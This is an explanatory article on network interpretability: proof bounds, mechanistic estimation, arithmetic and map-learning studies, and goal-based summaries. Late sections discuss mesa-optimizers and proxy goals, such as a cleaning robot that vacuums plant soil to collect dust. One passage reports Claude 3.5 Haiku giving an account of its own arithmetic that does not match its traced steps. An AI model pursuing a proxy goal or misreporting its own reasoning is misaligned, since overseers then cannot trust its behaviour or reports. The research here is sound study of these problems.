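| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
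| Check only pairs of numbers, with the worst case for the rest | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with further approximations to the weights | 2 million | 28.3% |

The second method relies on a property of this type of transformer. In the sequence 10, 25, 40, 7, the largest number is 40 and the last is 7. If the network gets the simpler sequences right, in which 10 and 25 never appear together, it must also get this one right. The third method also uses the finding that the attention a number gets hardly depends on which number comes last. This lets the program group all sufficiently small numbers and check only the worst of them.

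Even 28.3% is far above the 1.6% expected from guessing. But sampling is a better way to find out just the accuracy. Two mistakes in 3,000 random sequences would give 95% confidence that the network is more than 99.7% accurate. Unlike sampling, the proofs give guaranteed bounds, and the second and third methods also identify particular sequences that the network is sure to get right.

The proofs can also be used to grade a summary, because among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention fitted the summary more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method for assessing any account of a network's internal causes, however researchers arrived at it. The proofs mentioned earlier about networks that combine shuffles are also of this kind.

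### Why small errors loosen the bound

Suppose a summary leaves out 100 small effects, each changing an answer's score by at most 0.01 in either direction. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. Without information about the signs, a proof must allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost never make a mistake, but the proof can't certify any of its answers.

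Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying several weight matrices. One simple pattern describes the product very well. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would shorten the proof, but the worst-case combination of the resulting errors is orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the bound trivial.

Knowing how the parts fit together can recover some of the loss. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, and both depend on whether a certain number is large:

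| | First part | Second part | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number is large | 5 | between −5.1 and −4.9 | between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Number is small | −5 | between 4.9 and 5.1 | between −0.1 and 0.1 |

A program that finds the minimum of each part separately gets −5 and −5.1, which gives a lower bound of −10.1 on the score. No input produces a score that low, because the number would have to be small for the first part and large for the second. If the program first moves each row's average from the second part into the first, the minima are 0 and −0.1, which add up to the true minimum of −0.1. A trick of this kind raised the proved accuracy in the third method from 34.9% to 70.2%.

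Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation for why errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, a summary could describe a network very well in practice and still not lead to a useful proof.

### Bounds for modular addition

The first proofs covered transformers without the middle layer of neurons that most transformers have. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to this layer, using networks that add modulo 59 by the pizza method. Earlier researchers had found that the layer doubles an angle, but their only evidence came from running it on every input. Yip and colleagues wanted to know how the layer does this.

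They found that each neuron responds to its own angle φ, and that its outgoing weights use twice that angle. Adding up the neurons then resembles measuring the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. With w for the frequency, as before, the exact area is

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)),

where φ goes once round the circle. Apart from a factor that depends on a − b, this is the score the network needs for each answer c.

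A limited number of rectangles gives only an approximate area. Yip and colleagues bounded the error for the main part of the calculation without running the network on any inputs. As a share of the average size of the area, the errors for the four frequencies in one network were:

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proved upper bound | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

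A bound below 100% shows that the account captures something real, but these bounds are roughly 11 to 16 times the actual errors. The proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere and that errors never cancel. In the network, rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and these errors partly cancel. The researchers knew this but had no quick way to calculate the effect.

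They also found that the network's complete scores fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with 98% of the variation explained compared with 86%. The pizza summary leaves out a weaker wave that the neurons carry at twice the main frequency. This wave strengthens the right answer where the pizza method is weak, when a and b are nearly opposite each other on the circle.

### Estimating without proof

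Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with arguments that are right in typical cases. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, is working on such arguments. It wants to use a network's structure to estimate how often the network will do something, such as cause a catastrophe.

Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about 3 million samples, while observing one catastrophe would take around 10¹⁸. The estimate could be far too low if the conditions tend to occur together.

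The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate *mechanistic* if it is deduced from the structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones, but it has no formal definition of the term. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the idea with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average value.

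Estimating the average from 10,000 sampled numbers typically gives an error of about 0.01. A mechanistic estimator assumes that the values behave like independent coin flips, so its first estimate is zero. If the assumption is right, the true average is typically within about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, of zero, so this estimate is far more accurate than the sampled one. The estimator can also check some of the numbers, but each one changes the estimate only by that number's share of the total.

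Nobody has proved the independence assumption, and without it the estimate could be very inaccurate. The center holds that if such an assumption fails, there must be a reason, which someone could give to the estimator as advice. Its conjectures make this idea precise. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar, 2025) proposes a class of random networks as a test case for one of them.

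### The matching sampling principle

The *matching sampling principle* is the center's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computing. Suppose a network M takes two inputs, c and x, and the question is its average output over x for a given c. For an adding network, c could be the first number and x the second. An estimator G receives the weights, c and an explanation of the network. The principle claims that for every network design there is an estimator, and for every set of weights an explanation, such that:

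- The explanation is at most a constant multiple of the size of the weights.
- G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network N times.
- On average over c, the squared error of G is at most 1/N of the variance of M(c, x) over x, which is the expected squared error from N random samples.
- G is mechanistic.

The explanation has to work for many values of c because otherwise it could simply contain the answer. Even with this condition, the principle is only that an explanation exists. A second version also requires an algorithm that finds the explanation during training, using about as much compute as the training does.

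The principle requires an estimator only to match sampling because some networks contain patterns with no further explanation. Suppose a network's output depends on only 10 binary inputs, in an effectively random way. An estimator with time to check 512 of the 1,024 cases will do only slightly better than sampling. The center hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, which have more structure.

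The explanation is for an algorithm to read. People can judge it by the error of the resulting estimates without understanding it, so it can include thousands of small interactions that a proxy algorithm would have to leave out. However, it may not help anyone understand how the network works.

### Results for random and trained networks

The strongest result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates a network's average output without running it. The method starts with normally distributed inputs and works out how each layer changes the distribution.

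For example, suppose the total reaching a node follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the node replaces negative totals with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. This calculation needs no samples, while an average of 10,000 samples would typically be off by 0.006. In a real network, the totals in later layers don't follow exact bell curves and the nodes are correlated, so the method also tracks the correlations and the most important departures from the bell curve.

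The researchers proved that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently small target errors, the time their best method needs grows more slowly with the network's width than the time sampling needs, by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers a restricted class of activation functions, but the experiments used ordinary ones. With 256 nodes per layer, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

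The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using as much compute as running 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities as low as about 1 in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. By comparison, running 5,695 samples without seeing the event would only show that its rate is probably below 1 in 1,900. But the error is an average over many random networks, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular one.

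Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems. Trained networks are much harder to estimate. According to the Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, training can make particular departures from the bell curve important, and the estimator would need information about which ones to track.

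Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how far there is to go. It describes small recurrent networks trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Weights | Length of list | Accuracy | Best mechanistic estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matches sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

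The researchers understood parts of the largest network. One node holds approximately the largest number so far, excluding the most recent one, and several others hold similar maximums. This was enough for them to build a better network by hand, which was 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other nodes are densely connected, and the researchers could not explain how the errors in their approximations combine, so they could not estimate how often the trained network fails.

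### Must someone run it to find out?

A more general objection is that no shorter algorithm can closely predict what some systems will do. If an agent acts in a complicated world and each action changes what it encounters next, there may be no quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it. Stephen Wolfram calls this *computational irreducibility*. In that case, any shorter algorithm would drift away from the agent's real behaviour, and only coarse descriptions such as "it usually reaches the exit" could be robust.

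The argument is convincing for exact predictions of long runs. If a summary predicts each action correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it predicts a run of 1,000 actions without error only 37% of the time. In a changing world, one wrong prediction can also make the later ones irrelevant, because the agent is no longer in the predicted situation.

But people who want to bound an error rarely need to predict the exact course of a run. They need a rate, which can be easy to estimate even when each case is hard. For example, working out whether a large number has an even or odd number of prime factors generally means factoring it, but if even counts as +1 and odd as −1, zero is probably an excellent estimate of the average over many such numbers. Some exact claims can also be made. If a simple program blocks every payment above 1,000 dollars, no larger payment will go through,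 however unpredictable the agent that requests it.

A coarse description is reliable only if the details it drops have little effect on what it predicts. For example, whether a sum reaches 1,000 is a coarse question, but the answer can depend on the last digit of one of the numbers, since 445 + 555 reaches 1,000 and 445 + 554 does not. Whether an agent ever causes a disaster is also a coarse question, and the answer may depend on one rare detail.

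The objection is stronger for someone who has only the finished weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, reading them would not help. The center therefore proposes watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms, but it admits that it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of turning such structure into advice.

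Ordinary training isn't designed to scramble anything, and the networks that find the largest of four numbers were simple enough for short proofs. The 432-weight network may be too complex for short proofs despite its very small size, or its researchers may just not have found the right method yet. The irreducibility argument shows only that some computations have no shortcut, so we can't use it to tell which of these cases a particular large network resembles.

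## Comparing the summary with the intended algorithm

If we know how often a summary's output differs from the network's, and how often it differs from the intended algorithm's, we can bound how often the network differs from the intended algorithm. For example, if the summary differs from the network on 2% of inputs and from the intended algorithm on 4.5%, the network and the intended algorithm must differ on between 2.5% and 6.5% of inputs.

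### Combining the two errors

Write N, S and T for the outputs of the network, the summary and the intended algorithm, and d for the share of inputs on which two of them differ. If N and T differ on some input, S can't equal both, so S differs from at least one of them. Therefore

d(N, T) ≤ d(N, S) + d(S, T) = 2% + 4.5% = 6.5%.

In the same way, wherever S and T differ, N differs from at least one of them. So d(S, T) ≤ d(N, S) + d(N, T), which gives

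d(N, T) ≥ d(S, T) − d(N, S) = 4.5% − 2% = 2.5%.

This is the *triangle inequality*, named after the fact that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two put together.

Both extremes can occur. There are 10,000 pairs of numbers from 00 to 99, and the simpler rule, which ignores the incoming carry when it decides whether to carry onward, gets 450 of them wrong. Suppose the simpler rule is the summary, column addition is the intended algorithm, and the network departs from the rule on 200 pairs:

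| Where the network departs from the rule | Its answers there | Total wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On pairs the rule gets wrong | Right | 250 (2.5%) |
| On pairs the rule gets wrong | Wrong in another way | 450 (4.5%) |
| On pairs the rule gets right | Wrong | 650 (6.5%) |

All three rates must refer to the same inputs. Suppose a network follows the simpler rule, and someone tests it only on sums without carries. The summary "it adds correctly" then matches the network on every test, and it matches column addition on all sums. The bound seems to be 0%, although the network gets 4.5% of random two-digit sums wrong. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines success as the probability of a correct output on a stated test distribution. A strong form of the definition requires the error to be small for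 every valid way of dividing the problems between training and testing.

The bound also fails for some other measures of disagreement. Suppose three predictors give "yes" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0.51 from the first to the second and 0.14 from the second to the third, but 1.61 from the first to the third.

The upper limit on how often the network departs from the intended algorithm cannot be lower than the summary's error rate. If a summary matches the intended algorithm perfectly but is wrong about the network on 2% of inputs, the network departs from the intended algorithm on 2% of inputs. To show that the network fails on fewer than one input in 1,000, a summary would need a fidelity above 99.9%. A rough summary can still show that the gap between the network and the intended algorithm is large. The simpler rule gets 17.4% of random five-digit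 sums wrong, so a network that matches it on 95% of them must get at least 12.4% wrong.

If the intended outputs are available for a sample of inputs, comparing the network with them directly is better than relying on this bound. The summary is still useful for predicting where the errors will be.

### Four kinds of gap

Two networks with the same error rate can depart from the intended algorithm in very different ways:

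- The network gives the intended outputs by other steps. This is often harmless, as with the networks that do modular addition by rotating points on a circle.
- The network has learned a shortcut, a rule that agrees with the intended one on the training inputs but not on all inputs.
- The network has learned an incomplete version of the intended algorithm. Quirke and Barez's transformer, for instance, passes a carry through one column that totals 9 but not through two.
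- The network uses a patchwork of rules, each of which handles some of the inputs, and no single simple summary covers them all.

These kinds overlap. The simpler rule, for instance, is an incomplete version of column addition and, with some training sets, also a shortcut.

Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that such patchworks are common. His *fractured understanding hypothesis* is that networks often capture real regularities, but their competence is spread over fragments that are each reliable only locally. He points out that a network whose nodes replace negative totals with zero divides its inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. That description is exact, but for a large network the list of regions would be far too long to serve as a summary.

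A patchwork is also the hardest of the four to establish, because researchers who can't find a simple algorithm may have tried to describe the network in the wrong terms, as they did with the networks that multiply modulo a prime.

### Rules that fit the training data equally well

A network can get all its training examples right and still differ from the intended algorithm, because many rules fit the same examples. For example, when two seven-digit numbers with random digits are added, a carry passes through six columns in a row only if the units produce a carry and the other six columns each total 9. The probability of this is 0.45 × 0.1⁶, or 0.45 in a million, so a training set of a million sums has about a 64% chance of containing no such case. In that case, a rule that passes carries through at most five columns fits the data as well as column addition does. A test on 10,000 more sums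 from the same source would almost certainly not distinguish the two rules either.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) drew attention to this problem, which they called *underspecification*, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data. These predictors may behave differently when people use them on other data.

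When several rules fit the training data equally well, the one the network learns depends on its design, its starting weights and the details of training. The tendency to learn some rules rather than others is called *inductive bias*. It can favour the intended rule, but a good training score does not show that it did, because the other rules would score just as well.

### Arithmetic in language models

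Baeumel and colleagues' rule for language models trained on ordinary text describes an incomplete version of column addition. Under the rule, a model looks only one column ahead for a carry, and guesses when that column totals 9. Baeumel and colleagues calculated that a model following it would get the first digit of a three-digit sum right 97.4% of the time. Without worked examples in the prompt, Gemma-7B scored 97.1% and Mistral-7B 94.6%.

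The match depends on wrongly treating all 19 possible totals of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up 10% of the time, so guessing in those cases would be wrong on 5% of all sums, giving a predicted score of about 95%. Gemma scores higher, which suggests that it has some information about the units.

The pattern of errors is a better test than accuracy. Baeumel and colleagues wrote five sets of 100 sums, each with a different pattern of carries. Mistral and Gemma had trouble with the first digit in the two sets where the tens digits total 9, and did well on the other three. The rule also predicts that adding more numbers will be harder. With four numbers, the carry can be as large as 3, and 9 of the 37 possible column totals leave it uncertain. Counted the same way, the predicted accuracy drops to 87.8%.

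*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) found something closer to a patchwork than to a single algorithm. The study tested four language models, mainly Llama-3-8B, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". These models treat each number up to some limit as a single unit of text, so they produce the whole answer in one step instead of digit by digit. The researchers replaced activations with those from other prompts to find which parts of the models mattered. About 200 neurons in each later layer, 1.5% of the total, were enough to get most answers right.

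Each of these neurons responds to some pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) lists the other types, which include neurons for remainders, digit patterns and pairs of equal numbers. No neuron performs the subtraction, but their combined effect can give the right answer the highest score. Suppose one neuron adds a point to answers from 150 to 180, another adds a point to answers from 140 to 165, and a third adds a point to answers ending in 8. Then 148 and 168 get two points each, and 158, the right answer, gets three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a *bag of heuristics*.

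Ninety-one percent of the important neurons could be assigned to a type. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the prompts that fit that type by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced it less on other prompts. This is good evidence that the neurons do what their labels describe.

The summary explains the model's mistakes much less well. Prompts with wrong answers had more matching neurons on average, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected too few. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer was slightly smaller on those prompts. "It uses a bag of heuristics" therefore describes the kind of computation but doesn't predict which sums the model will get wrong. The researchers also chose the types of heuristic themselves, and they caution that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

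In a 2025 report, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model computes the sum's approximate size, another computes its last digit, 5, and the model combines the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This explanation, itself a summary of the network, matches the method taught at school but not the steps the researchers traced.

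Larger models can still make recognizable mistakes on long sums. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, gave seven model configurations 100 sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Two kinds of error explained most of the failures:

- In a *misalignment*, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. For 555555 + 123456, a shift of one place gives 5679006.
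- In a *close carry error*, the model carries when a column totals 9, or fails to carry when it totals 10, counting any incoming carry.

These accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Misalignment seems to depend on how a model divides text. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three and was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three.

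Close carry errors looked largely random, as if the model failed at each close carry independently with some probability p. The chance of handling n close carries without an error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. In long random sums, about 19% of columns total 9 or 10, so a 100-digit sum has about 19 close carries. If p were 1%, the model would handle all of them correctly 83% of the time. This pattern doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of gap. The best short summary would be column addition with occasional errors at close carries, which predicts how often errors occur and which columns are at risk, but not which particular sums will fail.

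The newest models in this test date from 2025, so the error rates may not hold for current ones. For anyone who needs correct sums, the most useful comparison is with Gemini running code. The remaining mistakes in that comparison occurred when the model didn't use the code or copied its result wrongly.

### A map of Manhattan

The correct answers are known for addition, but people also hope that networks will learn things nobody wrote down, such as a street map from a list of journeys. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each route gives a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" and "east". The transformers learned to predict the next turn, and nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal.

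A high share of legal next moves can be weak evidence that a network tracks the state of a game. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game on a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible, so a model with the right map should accept the same ones after both. If the routes end at different intersections, some continuation should be legal after only one. The models did badly on these tests. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' outputs contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' navigation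 also broke down when they were forced to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true map.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied one of these models, which had been trained on random walks instead of efficient routes, and found a direction in its activations for almost every intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90% of the time. To check that the model uses this information, they edited the activations to move the taxi's recorded position next to its destination. In 200 tests, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the activation directions for random intersections.

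If the model has the map, its illegal turns must have another cause. Beckmann and colleagues attribute most of them to interference. The model represents thousands of intersections as directions in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the directions overlap. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, noise can activate the wrong one, and the model may take a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual position. This happens especially when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. These conditions held in 0.1% of situations in the usual data and 5.4% in one of the tests.

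Strengthening the signal for the correct position reduced the share of rides with an illegal turn from 8.5% to 2.7% in that test. With forced detours, the share of rides that reached the destination rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The second improvement is modest, so weak position signals explain only some of the failures on detours.

The reply doesn't rescue the other models. These are Beckmann and colleagues' results for three kinds of training route:

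| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Streets recovered | Detour rides completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest paths with variations | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The first model was smaller than the others, but the second and third were the same size, so size can't explain the difference between those two. A network trained only on efficient routes can probably predict them well without learning most of the map, so this is likely a learned shortcut.

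The two papers disagree less about the random-walk model than they seem to. Vafa and colleagues define whether a model has recovered a map by the sequences it accepts, and this model fails by that definition. But "it has no coherent map" describes its internal steps poorly, and "it follows a map of Manhattan" doesn't predict its illegal turns. A better summary is that it has a mostly correct map and an unreliable record of its own position. "Mostly" seems fair because in a second test of the streets, when the researchers inserted an intersection and a move and looked for the next intersection, the right one came first only 76.6% of the time.

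### From orbits to forces

A network can use different steps from the intended algorithm without harm until someone wants it to do something new. Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the shapes of their orbits. Newton's laws give the same orbits and also the force on each planet.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits. It predicted the paths of planets accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force at each point. It predicted these forces poorly, and the formulas that best described its predictions did not resemble Newton's law and changed depending on which solar systems were sampled.

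They designed a more general test of this kind for tasks with a limited number of states, such as positions in a board game:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the network further on a few labelled examples.
3. Check whether it gives the same label to inputs that lead to the same state.
4. Check whether it gives different labels to inputs that lead to different states, as often as it should.

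Both checks are necessary because a network that always outputs 1 passes the first perfectly. In the board game Othello, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same legal moves.

This test measures how a network learns, which is not quite the same as what it computes now. A network might contain the right state in a form that a little extra training doesn't use. Beckmann and colleagues' results give some reason to take this seriously. In their random-walk model, intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions, yet the model still distinguishes them. The similarity even helps when the model mistakes one intersection for another, because a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

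Still, people who want to adapt a network to new tasks care about how it learns. Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on their test also did better after further training on tasks that depend on the state. The reason for the failure on forces is less clear. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines this question and notes that the failure occurred even with 20 billion units of training data.

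### Trained and compiled networks

Unlike the studies above, which compare a network with an algorithm that is not written as a network, *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) compares trained networks with networks whose weights were set directly to carry out the intended algorithm, a technique called *neural compilation*. A compiled network shows that the architecture can carry out the algorithm, so if a trained network with the same architecture falls short, the cause is the training.

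They studied three textbook algorithms for graphs, which are sets of points with links between them. *Breadth-first search* explores a graph outwards from a starting point, one layer at a time. *Depth-first search* follows one path as far as it can, then backs up and tries another. *Bellman–Ford* finds the shortest routes by repeatedly updating its best distance to each point. On graphs of the sizes used in training, the trained networks were about 99% accurate on all three. On larger graphs, the results were very different:

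| Algorithm | Average accuracy | Best network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% | 99.7% |
| Bellman–Ford | 86.6% | 92.2% |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% | 21.0% |

For depth-first search, the networks had learned something that works at familiar sizes but rarely at others. Saldyt and Kambhampati suggest that training finds algorithms more easily when many of their steps can happen at once. Breadth-first search can process a whole layer together, while depth-first search seems to need its steps in order. They also tested a simpler explanation, that depth-first search has longer and more complicated training examples. Making the breadth-first examples just as sequential left breadth-first accuracy at 92.9%, and simplifying the depth-first examples left depth-first accuracy at 11.7%. Still, three algorithms are not many to base a general rule on.

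The networks that gave good answers didn't closely follow the intended steps either. The training data contained each algorithm's intermediate states, such as which points it had visited, as well as its answers. The networks predicted these states well only for the first few steps. Their attention patterns also resembled the compiled ones early on and then diverged. A network's accuracy was not strongly related to how closely it followed the algorithm. Networks trained on breadth-first search without the intermediate states averaged 98.7%.

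A mismatch with a compiled network is only weak evidence that a trained network uses a different algorithm, though. Saldyt and Kambhampati's compiled networks keep each variable, such as a distance, in a single number, while a trained network may spread it over many. Saldyt and Kambhampati also suggest that trained networks may do some of the computation for Bellman–Ford in their output layers.

### What to do about a gap

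One remedy is to change the training data. Training on random walks produced a far better map than training on shortest paths, and adding difficult sums helped small transformers learn to carry. Beckmann and colleagues suggest also training on long rides that are still far from their destination. A good summary helps here by showing which cases the data lack. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) instead changes the form of the examples. It trains on written-out steps that go from left to right, the order in which a language model writes, and that keep a temporary answer.

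Changing what the network has to predict can also help. Beckmann and colleagues compared two small random-walk models, one of which also had to predict its own next internal state. With this extra task, the share of streets they could recover rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, but the share of detour rides completed rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

Another approach is to start from the intended algorithm and constrain the weights. Compiling the algorithm into the network isn't enough if training continues. Saldyt and Kambhampati found that further training could lead away from the correct solution. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem the *algorithmic alignment gap*, in which a network's design follows a known algorithm but its trained weights no longer have a clear relation to it.

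Their solution is to limit how far the weights can move. If Θ₀ is the list of weights that carries out the algorithm and Θ is the list after training, they require

‖Θ − Θ₀‖ ≤ R,

where the left side is the straight-line distance between the two lists. They also prove that, if small changes to the weights don't change the outputs too much, a bound on the difference between the error on the training data and the error on new data grows in proportion to R/√M, where M is the number of training examples. Halving R therefore tightens the bound as much as collecting four times as many examples.

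A small change in the weights can still make a large difference to the algorithm. Suppose a node in an adding network carries when a column's total exceeds 9.5. Lowering this threshold to 8.9 changes one weight by 0.6, and the network now also carries when the total is 9. The distance limit makes it more likely that the original description still roughly applies, but confirming this requires checking the trained network.

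If nobody can remove the gap, people can restrict how they use the network. The network discussed earlier differs from the simpler rule on 2% of two-digit sums. A short program can detect every sum on which the rule is wrong and send it to a calculator. The rule is right on the other 95.5% of sums, so the network can be wrong there only where it departs from the rule. It therefore makes errors on at most 2% of all sums (2.1% of those it still handles), compared with up to 6.5% without the check. This works only if the sums in use resemble those used to measure the 2%. If the network is a patchwork that no one can summarize, there is no rule for choosing which inputs to send elsewhere, and the safest restriction is to use the network only on kinds of input that people have tested thoroughly.

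## Summaries that describe a system by its goal

People who can't follow a system's steps often describe its goal instead. "It is trying to achieve X" is also a proxy algorithm, though a very coarse one: choose the available actions that lead to X.

Suppose someone says that a delivery robot is trying to reach the kitchen. We can predict from this summary that the robot will go round a chair that blocks its usual route, which we could not predict from a list of its past movements. This works because the summary does not distinguish between routes to the kitchen. For the same reason, it leaves out which route the robot will take, how it finds one and what it might knock over.

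The summary also assumes that the robot can find a way round the chair. If the robot gets stuck, it may have a different goal or it may just steer badly, and this one failure doesn't show which. But if it steers round the chair and then drives to the garage, the summary is wrong about the goal.

### Goals that fit anything

If any goal is allowed, every system has one that describes it perfectly. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, whose goal could be to behave exactly as it does. This description has perfect fidelity but explains nothing, like a list of every input with its output.

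Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a test for whether a goal summary is justified. It calculates the probability of the observed behaviour in two ways:

- if the system pursues some goal: the sum over goals of P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)
- if it follows some fixed rule for moving: the sum over rules of P(behaviour | rule) × P(rule)

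A goal summary is justified if the first probability is higher. They tried this on paths through a small grid. In the table, a smaller number means a better fit:

| Behaviour | −log probability, goals | −log probability, fixed rules | Probability that it has a goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the target wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the target used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
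| Loses its way from a new starting point | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The test therefore distinguishes a system that competently pursues the wrong goal from one that merely fails. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that sensible starting probabilities for the goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments get larger.

### A network need not contain a search

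Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* only if it searches through possible outputs or plans to find ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap does no such search, so it is not an optimizer, even though a person designed it to keep water in the bottle. If training produces a network that is an optimizer, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*. The *behavioural objective* is the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve, whether or not the system contains a search.

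Saying that a network "is trying to win" can be a claim about its outputs or about its internal steps. If the description predicts the outputs well, that supports only the claim about outputs. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a network that searches will have a coherent goal, but they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one.

### Approximating a goal or correlating with it

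A mesa-optimizer's goal can differ from the one it was meant to learn in several ways. In *approximate alignment*, the network has learned roughly the intended goal, with some error because it can't represent the goal exactly. In *proxy alignment*, it has learned a different goal that goes along with the intended one in training. (The "proxy" here is a goal inside the network, not someone's description of the network.)

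One of Hubinger and colleagues' examples is a cleaning robot that tries to maximize the dust in its vacuum cleaner. With invented scores, its choices look like this:

| Option | Intended goal: cleanliness | Approximate goal | Correlated goal: dust collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vacuum the floor | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Vacuum the soil in a plant pot | −5 | −4 | 50 |

If there are no plant pots in training, all three goals lead to a clean floor. Once there is a pot, the robot whose goal is to collect dust empties it.

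If an approximate goal's scores are never off by more than ε, its top-ranked option is at most 2ε worse than the best option, because the top-ranked option's score may be ε too high and the best option's score ε too low. In the table, ε is 1. A correlated goal has no such bound outside training. But the approximate goal's bound holds only if ε covers every option the robot might meet, and a goal that is accurate to within 1 in training may be much less accurate elsewhere.

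Hubinger and colleagues also describe a system that behaves well only because it makes a mistake. Suppose a robot's goal is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly treats the dirt it cleans up as destroyed. It will clean well until it learns that the dirt still exists. A summary that gives only the goal would not explain this behaviour, which also depends on the robot's mistake.

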